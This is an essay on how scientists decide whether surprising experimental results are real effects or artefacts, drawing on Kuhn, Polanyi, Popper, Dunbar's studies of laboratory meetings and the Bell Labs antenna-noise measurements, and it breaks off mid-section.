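# Telling meaningful experimental results from ignorable anomalies: how scientists decide, and whether AI systems can learn to

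## What an anomaly is, and why most are set aside

In experimental science, an anomaly is a result that differs from what the experimenter expected or what accepted theory predicts. Some anomalies have opened up whole fields, but most come from faulty equipment, bad samples, mistakes in the analysis or chance. Unexpected results are so common in laboratories that nobody could follow up all of them. Scientists therefore have to decide whether to investigate a result, usually before they know what caused it.

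The historian of science Thomas Kuhn did much to popularise the term "anomaly" in his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn argues that discovery begins when scientists recognise that nature does not match the expectations set by their paradigm, which is the theory, methods and model solutions that a field takes for granted. Discovery is complete only once they have adjusted the theory so that it predicts the strange result. Working scientists use the word more loosely, so a wrong meter reading caused by a blown fuse also counts as an anomaly until someone finds the fault.

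### Noise, artefacts and real effects

Any instrument reading has many causes, and most of them have nothing to do with the question being studied. Woodward, in *Data and Phenomena* (1989), points out that many of these causes are peculiar to one experimental arrangement or detector. The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted by Boyd in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), describes an example from the 1880s, when Albert Michelson was trying to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Horses passing outside shook the building enough to ruin the experiment, and Michelson eventually moved to the country and floated the apparatus in mercury. The horses added noise, which is random variation that would not recur if one repeated the measurement.

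A real effect is a result that the thing under study produces, whether or not it turns out to be important. *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* (Feest, 2022) quotes James Bogen and Woodward, who wrote that we should expect a phenomenon to have stable characteristics that a variety of procedures can detect. That is why experimenters who distrust their equipment try different equipment.

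An artefact is a result that the apparatus, procedure or analysis produces and that somebody mistakes for a feature of the thing studied. Artefacts are more troublesome than noise because they can recur. Crease (2022), in *Avoiding artefacts*, recalls a school experiment on Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electric charges. The readings disagreed with the law, and they still did after Crease took several more and re-measured the distance between the charged spheres and the twist in the wire that held one of them. The teacher eventually found that the power supply was faulty. Biologists using the electron microscope saw a structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, and for some years took it for a new part of the cell. The way they prepared the samples had created it.

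It is hard to say what all artefacts have in common. The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen watched two synthetic biologists at Princeton struggle for months to convince reviewers that their main result counted as a result. One reviewer had called it an artefact. The biologists had made something new without knowing exactly how, and they thought they did not need to know. They replied that the reviewer had misunderstood the word "artefact". Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science, found none, and wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver.

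Their paper, *Experimental Artefacts* (2021), defines an artefact in two parts. The causal part is that an experiment relies on a chain of causes from the thing studied to the reading, and an artefact arises when some other process interferes with that chain. The pragmatic part is that what the researcher wants to learn determines which processes count as interference. WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* illustrates the definition with kidney stones, which scatter sound waves and so make sparkles on a sonogram. The sparkles are artefacts to an anatomist, since nothing in the kidney sparkles, but they are useful to a doctor looking for stones.

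The pragmatic part arguably doesn't let researchers call anything they like a result. The sparkles have the same cause for the anatomist and the doctor, and once either has chosen a question, whether the chain is intact is a matter of fact.

Feest reaches a similar view by examining the inferences researchers draw. In a 1988 psychology experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth rated cartoons as slightly funnier than people who held it with their lips. The psychologists concluded that using the muscles of a smile heightens amusement directly, without the person first noticing the smile. For Feest, that conclusion holds only if the pen engaged the right muscles, the ratings measured felt amusement, and nothing else interfered. Researchers produce an artefact when they draw the conclusion and one of those background assumptions is false.

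### Which assumption failed

The same dependence on background assumptions causes trouble in the other direction, when a prediction fails. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the difficulty in 1906, and it now carries his name. A theory T predicts very little by itself. To get from T to an observation O, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions A1, A2 and so on, about the instrument, the sample, the surroundings and the mathematics. The logic then runs:

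- If T and A1 and A2 … and An are all true, O will follow.
- O does not follow.
- Therefore at least one of T, A1, A2 … An is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone can't determine which assumption was wrong. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, notes in *Science and Reality* (1946) that an astronomer may know a planet's path perfectly and still fail to see the planet in the predicted place, because a cloud has covered it or the ground has given way under the observatory.

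In *Crisis and the Emergence of Scientific Theories* and the chapter after it, Kuhn describes three well-known failures of Newton's mechanics, each with a different cause. For sixty years, the computed motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the Earth) was half the observed figure, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply the law had been wrong. The predicted speed of sound was also wrong, because Newton's calculation left out the warming of air when a sound wave compresses it. Experimenters who were studying heat for other reasons resolved that discrepancy. The third failure was Mercury's orbit, where the theory itself was wrong, and only general relativity removed the discrepancy. A physicist who always defended Newton's theory would have been right in two of the three cases, but could not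 have known in advance which one would be the exception.

In practice, experimenters can do more than the logic suggests, because they can test auxiliary assumptions separately. Crease's teacher advised doing this by substituting parts. Boyd makes a similar case for calibration, in which physicists test an instrument on a signal they already understand before using it on one they don't. Sometimes, though, the only sign that a detector works is that it finds the disputed effect, a problem known as the experimenter's regress. Each test also takes time, and someone has to decide that the anomaly deserves it.

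### Real, or worth pursuing

That decision is about pursuit, which means spending time and money on a result before anyone knows whether it is real. In *Experiment and theory building*, Patton (2010) follows the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin in separating pursuit from the question of whether the result is real, since the two are easily confused. Patton is mainly concerned with theories, but the distinction also applies to single results. Evidence can eventually settle whether a claim holds up, but it cannot fully settle which claims to work on at the start.

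Franklin's main example is the Fifth Force, a short-range addition to Newton's gravity that Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues proposed in 1986 after re-examining early measurements by Loránd Eötvös. Physicists thought it worth pursuing, some because they hoped to refute it. They did, but related experiments continued because they were interesting for other reasons. So it can be sensible to pursue a claim even if it turns out to be false.

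Pursuing an anomaly can also be worthwhile when people still disagree about what the original result was. In 1961 a Yale group at Brookhaven National Laboratory found too many unstable particles called kaons decaying into two pions. Under CP symmetry, a rule that physicists then thought fundamental, this should not have happened. The group rebuilt and improved every part of the equipment, but the excess remained. James Cronin and Val Fitch of Princeton designed an experiment to study that question alone, found that the symmetry fails, and won the 1980 Nobel Prize. Franklin still regards the Yale result as an artefact that prompted good work. Crease thinks this is too harsh, since part of the excess did come from the broken symmetry.

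Friction in fluids is the reverse case, a real effect that good scientists set aside. Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange knew it existed, but their theories could not explain it, so they measured it and entered it as a constant without trying to explain it. Patton compares it to white noise and thinks they were right. In Patton's account, it became worth pursuing in the 1850s, when Hermann von Helmholtz had a new theory of fluid motion that might explain it.

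### Polanyi's case for explaining things away

Polanyi bluntly defended ignoring anomalies, drawing on his own work as a chemist. He wrote that results in his laboratory formally contradicted the laws of nature "at every hour", and that he put this down to experimental error. He knew he might one day explain away a great discovery, as other scientists had. "Yet I shall continue to explain away my odd results," he wrote, because taking each one at face value would turn research into "a wild goose chase after imaginary fundamental novelties".

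Polanyi extended the argument to contradictions that everyone accepted as genuine. The periodic table was supposed to list the elements in order of atomic weight, but argon and potassium fit only in the reverse order, as do tellurium and iodine. Chemists kept the table anyway, and they were right to do so. Physicists later found that the proper ordering is by the charge of the nucleus, which removes the exceptions. Einstein's quantum theory of light likewise survived for twenty years despite openly conflicting with the evidence from diffraction.

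The physicist Lord Rayleigh followed up a small discrepancy in the density of nitrogen and discovered argon with William Ramsay. In 1947 his son, also Lord Rayleigh, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give up as much as a hundred electron volts each on hitting a metal wire. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, considered that this, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find nothing wrong with the experiment, but they did not believe the result or think the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi adds that they appear to have missed nothing by ignoring it.

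That last remark deserves less weight than Polanyi gives it. We know only in hindsight that the periodic table and the quantum theory of light survived. A real effect that everyone ignored and nobody rediscovered would be missing from the historical record, so the record makes ignoring anomalies look safer than it is. Polanyi did concede that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work, but he thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks and bunglers. The argument from limited time still holds, because it depends only on the premise that most odd results are errors.

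### When anomalies start to matter

Kuhn agreed that scientists don't have time to investigate every anomaly. One who tries, he wrote, "will seldom get significant work done". Replacing a theory, like retooling a factory, takes a lot of work, so scientists put it off until they must. Kuhn also thought that every theory always has some results that don't fit it, and that the same result can be a puzzle to one scientist and a refutation to another. For example, Joseph Priestley thought he had solved a problem within the phlogiston theory of burning, where Antoine Lavoisier saw a reason to reject the theory.

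Kuhn doubted that there was a general answer to what makes an anomaly worth concentrated attention, and offered historical cases instead. The failure to detect motion through the ether mattered because it bore on the basic principles of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Errors in Ptolemy's astronomy mattered partly because people needed a working calendar, and partly because astronomers had failed for so long to remove them. In chemistry, the weight that some substances gain on burning was a minor annoyance until new techniques for handling gases made it pressing. These are reasons to pursue an anomaly, but apart from the long record of failure, they have little to do with how likely the anomaly is to be real.

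Karl Popper, by contrast, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934; English translation 1959) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should look for such observations and accept the results. To deal with the Duhem problem, he proposed a rule that scientists may rescue a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption only if the change makes the whole system more testable.

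Kuhn replied that nothing in the history of science looks like this, since scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. Polanyi, without naming Popper, objected by posing a dilemma. The claim that scientists drop a theory whenever they accept an observation as evidence against it is true by definition, but the claim that they drop it whenever an observation formally contradicts it is false, as the periodic table shows.

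Popper counted a theory as refuted only when a reproducible effect contradicted it, so Polanyi's hourly contradictions would not qualify unless someone reproduced them. But Popper's rule is little help in choosing which odd readings are worth an extra week of trying to reproduce. The periodic table is a better test of the disagreement, because the contradiction there was reproducible and chemists tolerated it for decades before they had a testable way to resolve it. Polanyi seems to have been right about that case. Popper later allowed, in *Normal Science and Its Dangers* (1970), that some dogmatism is useful, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are.

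### Tacit knowledge

If no rule picks out the anomalies that matter, scientists who choose well must be guided by something else, which Polanyi thought was a skill. He observed that there are manuals for surveying, computation and testing materials, but none for conducting research, whose rules are "embodied in practice alone". He knew of cases in which even the best checks (reproducing a result, confirming it by an independent method, predicting something new from it) had all favoured a claim that proved false. The checks therefore left "a residue of personal judgment". He later called this kind of thing tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that a person can use but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words.

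The lack of a manual shows only that nobody has written one, not that nobody can. Polanyi argued that it is impossible, using an analogy with sight. Anyone can recognise an egg at a glance, but a person given the same surface as a list of coordinates might take years to find the shape. A computer can now fit a surface to such a list in a moment, which weakens the example. It keeps some force because somebody must still tell the computer what sort of surface to look for, and Polanyi's broader point was that infinitely many mathematical functions fit any finite set of measurements.

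Popper disliked this line of thought. The preface to the English edition of his book warns against faith in experts' special skill and personal authority. Boyd similarly worries that if an experimenter's "unspecifiable capacity for good judgment" decides how experiments come out, a theory of experimental knowledge has little left to explain. Boyd answers that particular features of an experiment can supply good reasons for a decision, and that other people can inspect those reasons.

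Tacit knowledge also makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Faith in science*, a paper on Polanyi and experiments in the social sciences, treats it as a limit on replication. If the original team relied on a skill they never wrote down, a second team can follow the published method exactly and still fail to find a real effect.

### A worked example

Some of this judgement can be put into arithmetic. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 unexpected results, of which 5 are real effects and 95 are artefacts. The base rate, the share of such results that are real, is then 5%. Without other evidence, that is also the prior probability that any one of them is real. Suppose also that repeating an experiment on the same equipment reproduces 90% of real effects and 30% of artefacts.

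On average, 4.5 of the 5 real effects and 28.5 of the 95 artefacts will pass the repeat. That makes 33 passes, so the probability that a result that passes is real is 4.5/33, or about 14%. By Bayes' theorem, if p is the prior probability that a result is real, r the share of real effects that pass and a the share of artefacts that pass, the new probability is pr / (pr + (1 − p)a). A different method used in place of the repeat might also reproduce 90% of real effects but only 3% of artefacts, because it does not share the first method's faults.

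| Check passed | Real effects left | Artefacts left | Probability of being real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Repeat on same equipment | 4.5 | 28.5 | about 14% |
| Different method | 4.5 | 2.85 | about 61% |

A successful repeat still leaves the result more likely false than true. Further repeats may not help much. If a steady fault, like Crease's power supply, caused the artefacts that passed the first repeat, they will pass every later one too, and the probability that the result is real will stay at 14%. The base rate matters just as much. In a laboratory where half of the unexpected results were real, one repeat on the same equipment would raise the probability to 75%.

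Checking a result also takes time. Suppose a one-week check will settle for certain whether a result is real. If the probability that it is real is 5%, the laboratory has to make 20 such checks, on average, for each real effect it finds, so the check is worth making only if a real effect is worth more than 20 weeks of the laboratory's time. For a result that has already passed a repeat on the same equipment, that threshold drops to a little over 7 weeks, and after it passes the test by a different method, to under 2.

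This is why quick checks are useful even when they are unreliable. Checking all 100 results decisively would take 100 weeks and find 5 real effects, or one every 20 weeks. If a repeat takes one day of a five-day week, the laboratory could repeat everything in 20 weeks and then spend 33 weeks decisively checking the results that passed. It would find an average of 4.5 real effects in 53 weeks, or one about every 12 weeks, but it would miss one real effect in ten.

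The calculation so far leaves out the value of finding a fault, which should also count because a bad power supply, for example, will spoil other experiments too. If each fault found is worth half a week, the threshold falls from 20 weeks to 10.5.

This still leaves some of the judgement Polanyi described, because somebody has to estimate the numbers. The physicists who dismissed Rayleigh's hydrogen atoms were making such estimates without saying so. If a decisive repeat would have taken four weeks, and a discovery bigger than fission was worth a thousand weeks of work, skipping the repeat made sense only if they thought Rayleigh had less than a 0.4% chance of being right.

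## Molecular biologists discussing unexpected results in laboratory meetings

In 1991 the psychologist Kevin Dunbar began a year in biology laboratories, recording what the scientists said to each other about their results. Neither Polanyi nor Kuhn had counted how often scientists set aside unexpected results, or recorded what made them change their minds.

Earlier psychology experiments had suggested that people handle contrary evidence badly. Dunbar and Klahr (2012), in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, describe the best known, in which Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but most people guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried only sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and then announced the wrong rule. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency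 to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. But biologists know a lot about their subject and often get misleading results, whereas Wason's puzzle required no specialist knowledge and the experimenter's answers were always correct.

### How Dunbar recorded the meetings

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar (1997) describes choosing four leading laboratories at a large American university, on the advice of scientists including a Nobel laureate. Dunbar spent the first four months getting to know the people and their projects, and finding out where new ideas came from. One of the main places was the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others, including the head of the laboratory, ask questions and suggest explanations. Interviews, notebooks and papers gave a poorer record, and the scientists often couldn't remember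 how they had arrived at an idea.

Dunbar interviewed the presenter before each meeting about their hypotheses, what they thought the data meant and what they planned to do next. He interviewed them again afterwards to check whether the discussion had changed anything. People with a background in molecular biology transcribed the tapes, and coders divided the transcripts into statements, each about a clause long. They labelled each statement for features such as the kind of reasoning the speaker was using and whether the result under discussion matched the prediction. Independent coders checked the labels.

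### Blame the method, then repeat

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein, Green and Dunbar, 2004) analysed 12 of these meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. The scientists were studying genes in bacteria, parasites and viruses. One wanted to know whether a host-cell enzyme or an HIV enzyme fills a four-base gap that arises during infection. They discussed 28 projects and 165 experiments. The experiments had produced 417 results, of which 223 (53%) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions.

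When a result matched the prediction, the scientists usually went on to the next experiment they had planned. When it didn't, they looked for a cause. For 196 of the 223 inconsistent results (88%), they blamed the method, suggesting for instance that the incubation temperature had been wrong. For the other 27, they turned to an existing or revised theory. Interviews after the meetings suggested that they started with the method because they knew how common experimental errors were, and so gave a surprise a low prior probability of being real. The paper doesn't estimate that probability.

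After blaming the method, the scientists followed up 154 of the 223 results by repeating the experiment unchanged, modifying the method, or including similar control conditions in other experiments. The inconsistent result came back in 84 cases. The scientists now gave a theoretical explanation for 51 of these and a methodological one for 33.

So in practice, these laboratories assumed that a surprising result was a mistake, repeated the experiment, and thought about the theory if the result came back. This was less dismissive than Polanyi's approach, because the biologists still tested most of the results they had attributed to error.

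Fugelsang and colleagues report that theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%, which somewhat exaggerates the change. The 12% is a share of all 223 results and the 61% is a share of the 84 that recurred, and the scientists may have been more inclined to follow up results for which they already had a theory. If all 27 of the results first explained theoretically were among the 84, they would have made up 32% of that group at the start. Even then, at least 24 results moved from a methodological explanation to a theoretical one, so recurrence does seem to have changed people's minds.

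The rule works poorly against steady faults like Crease's power supply. The scientists seem to have known this, since they still blamed the method for 33 results that had recurred. The published counts combine the different kinds of follow-up, so they don't show how many of the 51 had recurred after a change of method and how many had recurred only in a second run.

The initial scepticism is easier to defend. Fugelsang and colleagues point out that people who revised their theory after every contrary result would never form a firm view of anything. That seems clearly right when more than half of results are contrary.

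According to Dunbar and Klahr, the biologists also prepared for surprises by including many conditions and controls in their experiments. This was a practical answer to Duhem's problem, because the biologists could use the conditions and controls to tell where in the chain of causes an odd result had arisen.

Dunbar also found that early in a project, scientists ignored a surprise if it conflicted only with an assumption they had adopted to get the experiment to work, but paid attention if it conflicted with a central assumption of the field. Late in a project, they paid attention to both kinds of surprise. That makes sense if people spend the early part of a project getting the procedure to work, because an early surprise is then more likely to come from a fault in the procedure.

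### Students and the red pill

Fugelsang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with 32 students to test the effect of repeated evidence. Each student read a short description of a red pill, then saw the results for 40 patients, one at a time. Some patients had taken the red pill and others a blue one, and each was either happy or neutral. Some descriptions gave the red pill a plausible way of improving mood, such as keeping more serotonin available in the brain. Others gave it an irrelevant effect, such as stopping a species of bacterium from reproducing, and a third kind said its ingredients were unknown.

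The experimenters also varied how well the pill seemed to work. In the strong data, the share of happy patients was 70 percentage points higher with the red pill than with the blue, and in the weak data it was 30 points higher. After every ten patients, the students rated how likely it was that the red pill caused the happiness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Ratings were 2.03 points higher with strong data than with weak data when the pill had a plausible mechanism, but only 1.27 points higher when the mechanism was implausible, and 1.67 points higher when the students had no information about it. So the students partly discounted good evidence for a pill with an implausible mechanism. They gave that evidence more weight as they saw more patients, and after 40 patients the description of the mechanism no longer had a statistically significant effect on how they used the data, though a study of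 32 people could have missed a remaining effect. They were also quicker to accept that a plausible pill did little than that an implausible one worked. Fugelsang and Dunbar (2005), in *Brain-based mechanisms underlying complex causal thinking*, had 14 people do a similar task in a brain scanner and again found that data moved their ratings less when the mechanism was implausible.

The students behaved rather like the biologists, but the comparison is loose. Chance was the main thing that could mislead the students, and seeing more patients reduces its role. Unlike the biologists, they had no samples to contaminate or instruments to set up wrongly. Still, the experiment suggests that people don't need scientific training to start out sceptical and then change their minds as evidence accumulates.

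### An immunology laboratory

Dunbar's student Lisa Baker wrote a master's thesis on Dunbar's fourth laboratory, a large immunology group with 22 postdoctoral researchers. In *How Scientists Reason*, Baker (1994) asked whether scientists concentrate on unexpected results, as some discovery programs were designed to do, or ignore them, as the confirmation-bias experiments implied.

The thesis covers four meetings. Two researchers each presented at two of them, reporting 16 experiments with 70 conditions in total. A condition is one version of an experiment, such as cells treated with a particular antibody. The results were as predicted in 22 conditions and unexpected in 27. In the other 21, the presenter had made no prediction or Baker couldn't establish what it was. Baker identified the predictions from interviews and the talks, and in a few cases from what the presenter remembered afterwards,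 which is less reliable because people can misremember what they expected.

The laboratory's members paid attention to the surprises. The presenters' colleagues spoke up 176 times about unexpected results and 23 times about expected ones. Presenters and colleagues together proposed 41 new hypotheses about unexpected results and none about expected ones. These hypotheses concerned 14 of the 27 unexpected results, and nobody proposed a new hypothesis about the other 13 during the meetings.

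Two features helped predict which results led the scientists to propose a new hypothesis. One was whether the result contradicted the presenter's current hypothesis. A result can be unexpected without contradicting the hypothesis. For example, one presenter thought a certain molecule would protect animals from radiation, and it did, but far more than expected. The other was whether the result came from a control condition, which scientists include for comparison with the condition they are mainly interested in.

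| Unexpected result | Number | Led to a new hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the hypothesis, not in a control | 6 | 6 |
| Contradicted the hypothesis, in a control | 4 | 2 |
| Did not contradict a hypothesis, not in a control | 10 | 4 |
| Did not contradict a hypothesis, in a control | 7 | 2 |

If the 14 results that led to hypotheses had been distributed at random among the 27, they would have included all six in the top row only about 1% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for the pattern, because Baker had also tested each feature separately and found nothing statistically significant, and because the 27 results were not independent, since a discussion of one often covered others. The measure also favours the top row. A result that contradicts a hypothesis is an obvious reason to propose another, whereas the sensible response to a strange control may be to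 check the equipment, which wouldn't count as taking it up.

Baker warns that strange control results deserve attention. If the control has gone wrong, the whole experiment may have failed, and a scientist who ignores it may draw false conclusions from the other results.

Baker noticed other reasons for choosing between surprises. Some results were not followed up because nobody at the meeting could think of anything to say about them. One researcher, who was looking for a cure for a disease, did not aggressively pursue a result with broad theoretical implications. The cost of the follow-up, the likely reward and the chance of success also seemed to matter. Most of these, like Kuhn's, are reasons to pursue a result, not signs that it is real. They are better treated as suggestions than as findings, because they come from the same few meetings they are meant to explain, and from only two presenters.

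### Why Baker found so little explaining away

Baker also sorted the scientists' reasoning by its purpose. In 161 stretches of reasoning about unexpected results, the speaker was trying to build theory, in 18 the speaker was trying to explain the result away, and 76 did neither. Explaining away was therefore about 7% of the total, whereas the molecular biologists blamed the method for 88% of their inconsistent results. Both figures come from Dunbar's recordings, so the gap needs explaining.

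Part of it may be a real difference between laboratories. The choice of meetings must also have contributed, since Baker picked one of the two presenters because an important discovery happened at that presenter's second meeting. In work on how certain cells get into the brain, a single condition prompted 64 comments or questions from the group and 17 new hypotheses.

The difference in units probably matters more. The 2004 paper counted results, whereas the thesis counted stretches of talk. For example, scientists in a meeting might dismiss nine of ten surprises as mistakes, in one remark each, and then spend 60 remarks building theories about the tenth. They would have explained away 90% of the surprises, but in only 13% of their remarks (9 of 69). A laboratory could easily dismiss most surprises quickly and discuss at length the few that look promising.

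The categories differ too. Fugelsang and colleagues counted any attempt to find fault with the method as a methodological explanation. Baker counted reasoning as explaining away only if the speaker was trying to discount the result, and so might have classified someone who only wondered about the procedure as "neither".

The thesis and Dunbar's later report give different counts of unexpected results for what appear to be the same four meetings. The thesis has 27, and in 18 of those the presenter had a hypothesis that the result could support or contradict. Dunbar gives 18 unexpected results, 22 expected and 30 exploratory, so the other nine seem to have moved into the exploratory group. The laboratory drew new hypotheses from 52% of its unexpected results by the thesis's count, and from 67% by Dunbar's.

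### Seven responses to contrary data

Other psychologists tried to list everything that people do with data that contradict their theory. Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, arrived at seven responses:

1. Ignore the data.
2. Reject the data, because of a flaw in the method, random error or alleged fraud.
3. Exclude the data, on the ground that the theory was never meant to cover them.
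4. Hold the data in abeyance, in the hope that a later version of the theory will explain them.
5. Accept the data but reinterpret them so that they fit the theory.
6. Accept the data and make a minor change to the theory.
7. Accept the data and change to a different theory.

*The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes the first six responses as ways of discounting the data to protect the theory people started with. How firmly people hold the theory affects which response they choose. In an experiment that Baker describes, Chinn and Brewer gave some people a lot of evidence that a meteor impact had killed the dinosaurs. Those people were less likely than others to abandon the theory when they later saw evidence against it.

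Baker found that the immunologists rarely ignored, rejected or reinterpreted data. They also completely changed a theory only twice in the four meetings. More often, they started with only a vague theory and used unexpected results to fill in details. One scientist, for instance, found that a molecule protected one organ from radiation better than another, and adjusted the theory to allow for it.

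The list provides useful terms, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to laboratory work. It classifies responses by what happens to the theory, so it can't separate good judgement from stubbornness. For example, rejecting data because of a flaw in the method is right when there is a flaw. The list also has no entry for repeating the experiment, although the molecular biologists followed up 69% of their contrary results in some way. Baker, however, includes changing the method among scientists' possible responses. One immunologist whose results didn't quite fit his theory tried to rescue it with a different technique, and gave the theory up when that also failed.

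### When repeating costs too much

Biologists can often repeat an experiment, but astronomers may wait a long time for another telescope session. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton adapted Dunbar's method to film scientists analysing data in their own offices, in two cases where replication would have been slow and expensive. Two astronomers spent 53 minutes on images of a ring-shaped galaxy, trying to work out how its gas was moving. A physicist spent 15 minutes on the output of a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The astronomers remarked on 27 features of their data, and coders classed 9 of these as anomalies. The physicist remarked on 9 features, and coders classed 4 as anomalies.

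While looking at the same image, the astronomers referred back to each anomaly 7.4 times on average, and to each expected feature 1.7 times. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. These numbers are rough. Trickett, Trafton and colleagues (2001), in *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, had divided the same recordings differently and got averages of 3.0 and 1.25 for the physicist, but anomalies got more attention in both analyses.

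One anomaly in the galaxy was a patch with plenty of gas but no sign of new stars. The astronomers tried several explanations and rejected or gave up on all of them. One said they couldn't ignore the patch. The other agreed, but then suggested that they "gloss over it". They moved on, but kept coming back to the patch over the next 20 minutes or so. They thought of four more explanations, discussed whether it would be worth collecting more data, and suggested the patch as a subject for a computer model that one of them was going to build.

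Since they couldn't repeat the observation, the astronomers compared each anomaly with its surroundings. When they noticed an odd dip in the lines that showed the speed of the gas, they checked the rest of the image for similar dips and found none outside that region. This test is easy and can expose a local flaw, but it can't detect a fault that affects the whole image. They also considered faults in the data, and at one point suggested that some hydrogen seemed to be missing because the observations hadn't covered a wide enough range of speeds. They had little faith in some of their sources and called one telescope "that piece of garbage". The physicist trusted his model more. When a peak that he expected failed to appear, he too blamed the method first, suspecting the scale of the picture, and enlarged it until he could see the peak.

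Trickett and colleagues observed only three people for a little over an hour in total, so their study can't show what astronomers or physicists generally do. But these experts did pursue anomalies in data they openly distrusted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists take a surprise seriously only once they are sure it isn't an error.

### Results that dropped out

Scientists do much checking that doesn't come up in laboratory meetings. For *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) spent two years observing two materials science laboratories at an American university. They concentrated on failures to produce data, such as samples that wouldn't form and instruments that malfunctioned, which were very common. The scientists usually suspected their own work first, and only a handful of investigations began with doubts about a published technique or a collaborator's materials.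 Some ran small side experiments only to locate the fault. They often never identified the exact cause, and in some cases finding it wasn't their main aim.

Knowledge of their own samples and instruments, including how a setup had behaved in the past, helped the scientists most. Woo and Walsh found that this knowledge passed mainly between people who did similar tasks in the same laboratory, and that much of it was tacit. The scientists discussed their results as a group but mostly dealt with failures alone. If Dunbar's biologists worked the same way, they would have caught many artefacts at the bench without mentioning them at a meeting. The 223 inconsistent results would then be the ones left after unrecorded checks, and the transcripts would omit much of the judgement that comes with experience.

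Woo and Walsh also warn that habitual self-blame can delay the discovery that a published result is false. A scientist who can't reproduce the result may assume the mistake is their own and keep trying for a long time.

The most serious gap in all these studies is that they don't record whether the scientists were right. Of the 223 inconsistent results in the 2004 paper, the biologists did not follow up 69, and another 70 did not recur when they repeated the experiments. Some of those 139 results may have been real effects that the laboratories missed, perhaps because the effects appeared only under conditions that nobody had noted. Some of the 51 recurring results that the biologists explained theoretically may also have been artefacts. Dunbar reports that several of the projects led to papers in major journals, so the scientists can't have been choosing very badly, but those papers are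 evidence only about the results they kept. The transcripts can't show how many of the discarded results were real, so measuring how well the scientists chose would have required testing a sample of those results thoroughly.

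## Two real signals that were first set aside: antenna noise and the ozone hole

Dunbar's transcripts don't show whether the results that scientists set aside were real. Later work has settled that question for a few other results, including two that turned out to be real signals. Around 1960, engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, twice measured radiation left over from the early universe and attributed it to their equipment. In 1984, NASA had satellite readings of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but its software had marked them as suspect.

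### Adding up noise as temperatures

A radio antenna pointed at an empty patch of sky still delivers noise, because the air, the ground and the metal of the antenna all give off faint radio waves, and the amplifier adds noise of its own. Engineers express each contribution as a temperature, namely that of a resistor that would produce the same noise power. At these wavelengths the power is proportional to the temperature, so the contributions simply add:

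system temperature = sky + antenna + waveguide + amplifier + converter

The waveguide is the metal pipe that carries the signal to the amplifier, and the converter then lowers the signal's frequency. An error budget is a list like this one, with an estimate and an uncertainty for each item. If the measured total is higher than the sum of the estimates, either some of them are too low or the list is missing a source.

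In 1960 Bell Labs built a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna at Holmdel, New Jersey, to pick up signals bounced off Echo, a balloon satellite. The engineer E. A. Ohm described the receiver in *Project Echo* (1961). The receiver needed low noise to provide a good voice circuit with California.

Ohm estimated that the sky directly overhead contributed 2.3 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) of noise, the antenna 2.0, the waveguide 7.0, the amplifier 7.0 and the converter 0.6. These add up to 18.9 K, and their uncertainties add up to 3.0 K. Ohm then measured the whole system by injecting a known amount of noise from a lamp, and got 22.2 K, give or take 2.2, which was 3.3 K more than the estimated total.

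The budgeted total could be as high as 21.9 K, and the measured temperature could be as low as 20.0 K. Ohm concluded that the true figure lay in the overlap, at about 21 K, and that most of the components must be near the warm end of their ranges. Adding the uncertainties directly is cautious, since five independent estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But even if they are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, the difference between the measurement and the budget has an uncertainty of about 2.7 K. The excess was only 1.2 times that, which is weak evidence that anything was missing. Ohm's reasoning was sound as long as the list of components was complete, but it turned out to be incomplete.

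The budget also counted part of the signal as antenna noise. Ohm's figure of 2.0 K for the antenna came from otherwise unexplained noise in a 1959 receiver, and it was somewhat higher than measurements on a similar antenna implied. Robert Wilson, in the Nobel lecture *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), calculated that such a horn picks up less than 0.05 K from the ground. So the engineers had attributed an earlier anomaly to the antenna. Ohm's excess of 3.3 K is therefore so close to the modern value for the radiation, about 2.7 K, partly by luck.

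Ohm had little reason to look further, because the voice circuit worked and the system temperature varied by a few degrees from day to day. A better measurement would have required switching to a cold reference source, which Wilson notes communications systems don't have.

### An excess that the receiver could not explain

Wilson and Arno Penzias began converting the horn for astronomy in 1963. They wanted to measure a faint halo of radio emission around our galaxy. Radio astronomers normally point the antenna at a source, then at the sky beside it, and subtract one reading from the other. This removes the equipment's noise, but also any signal equally strong in every direction. Because we are inside the galaxy, no patch of sky is free of the halo, so Penzias and Wilson needed an absolute measurement.

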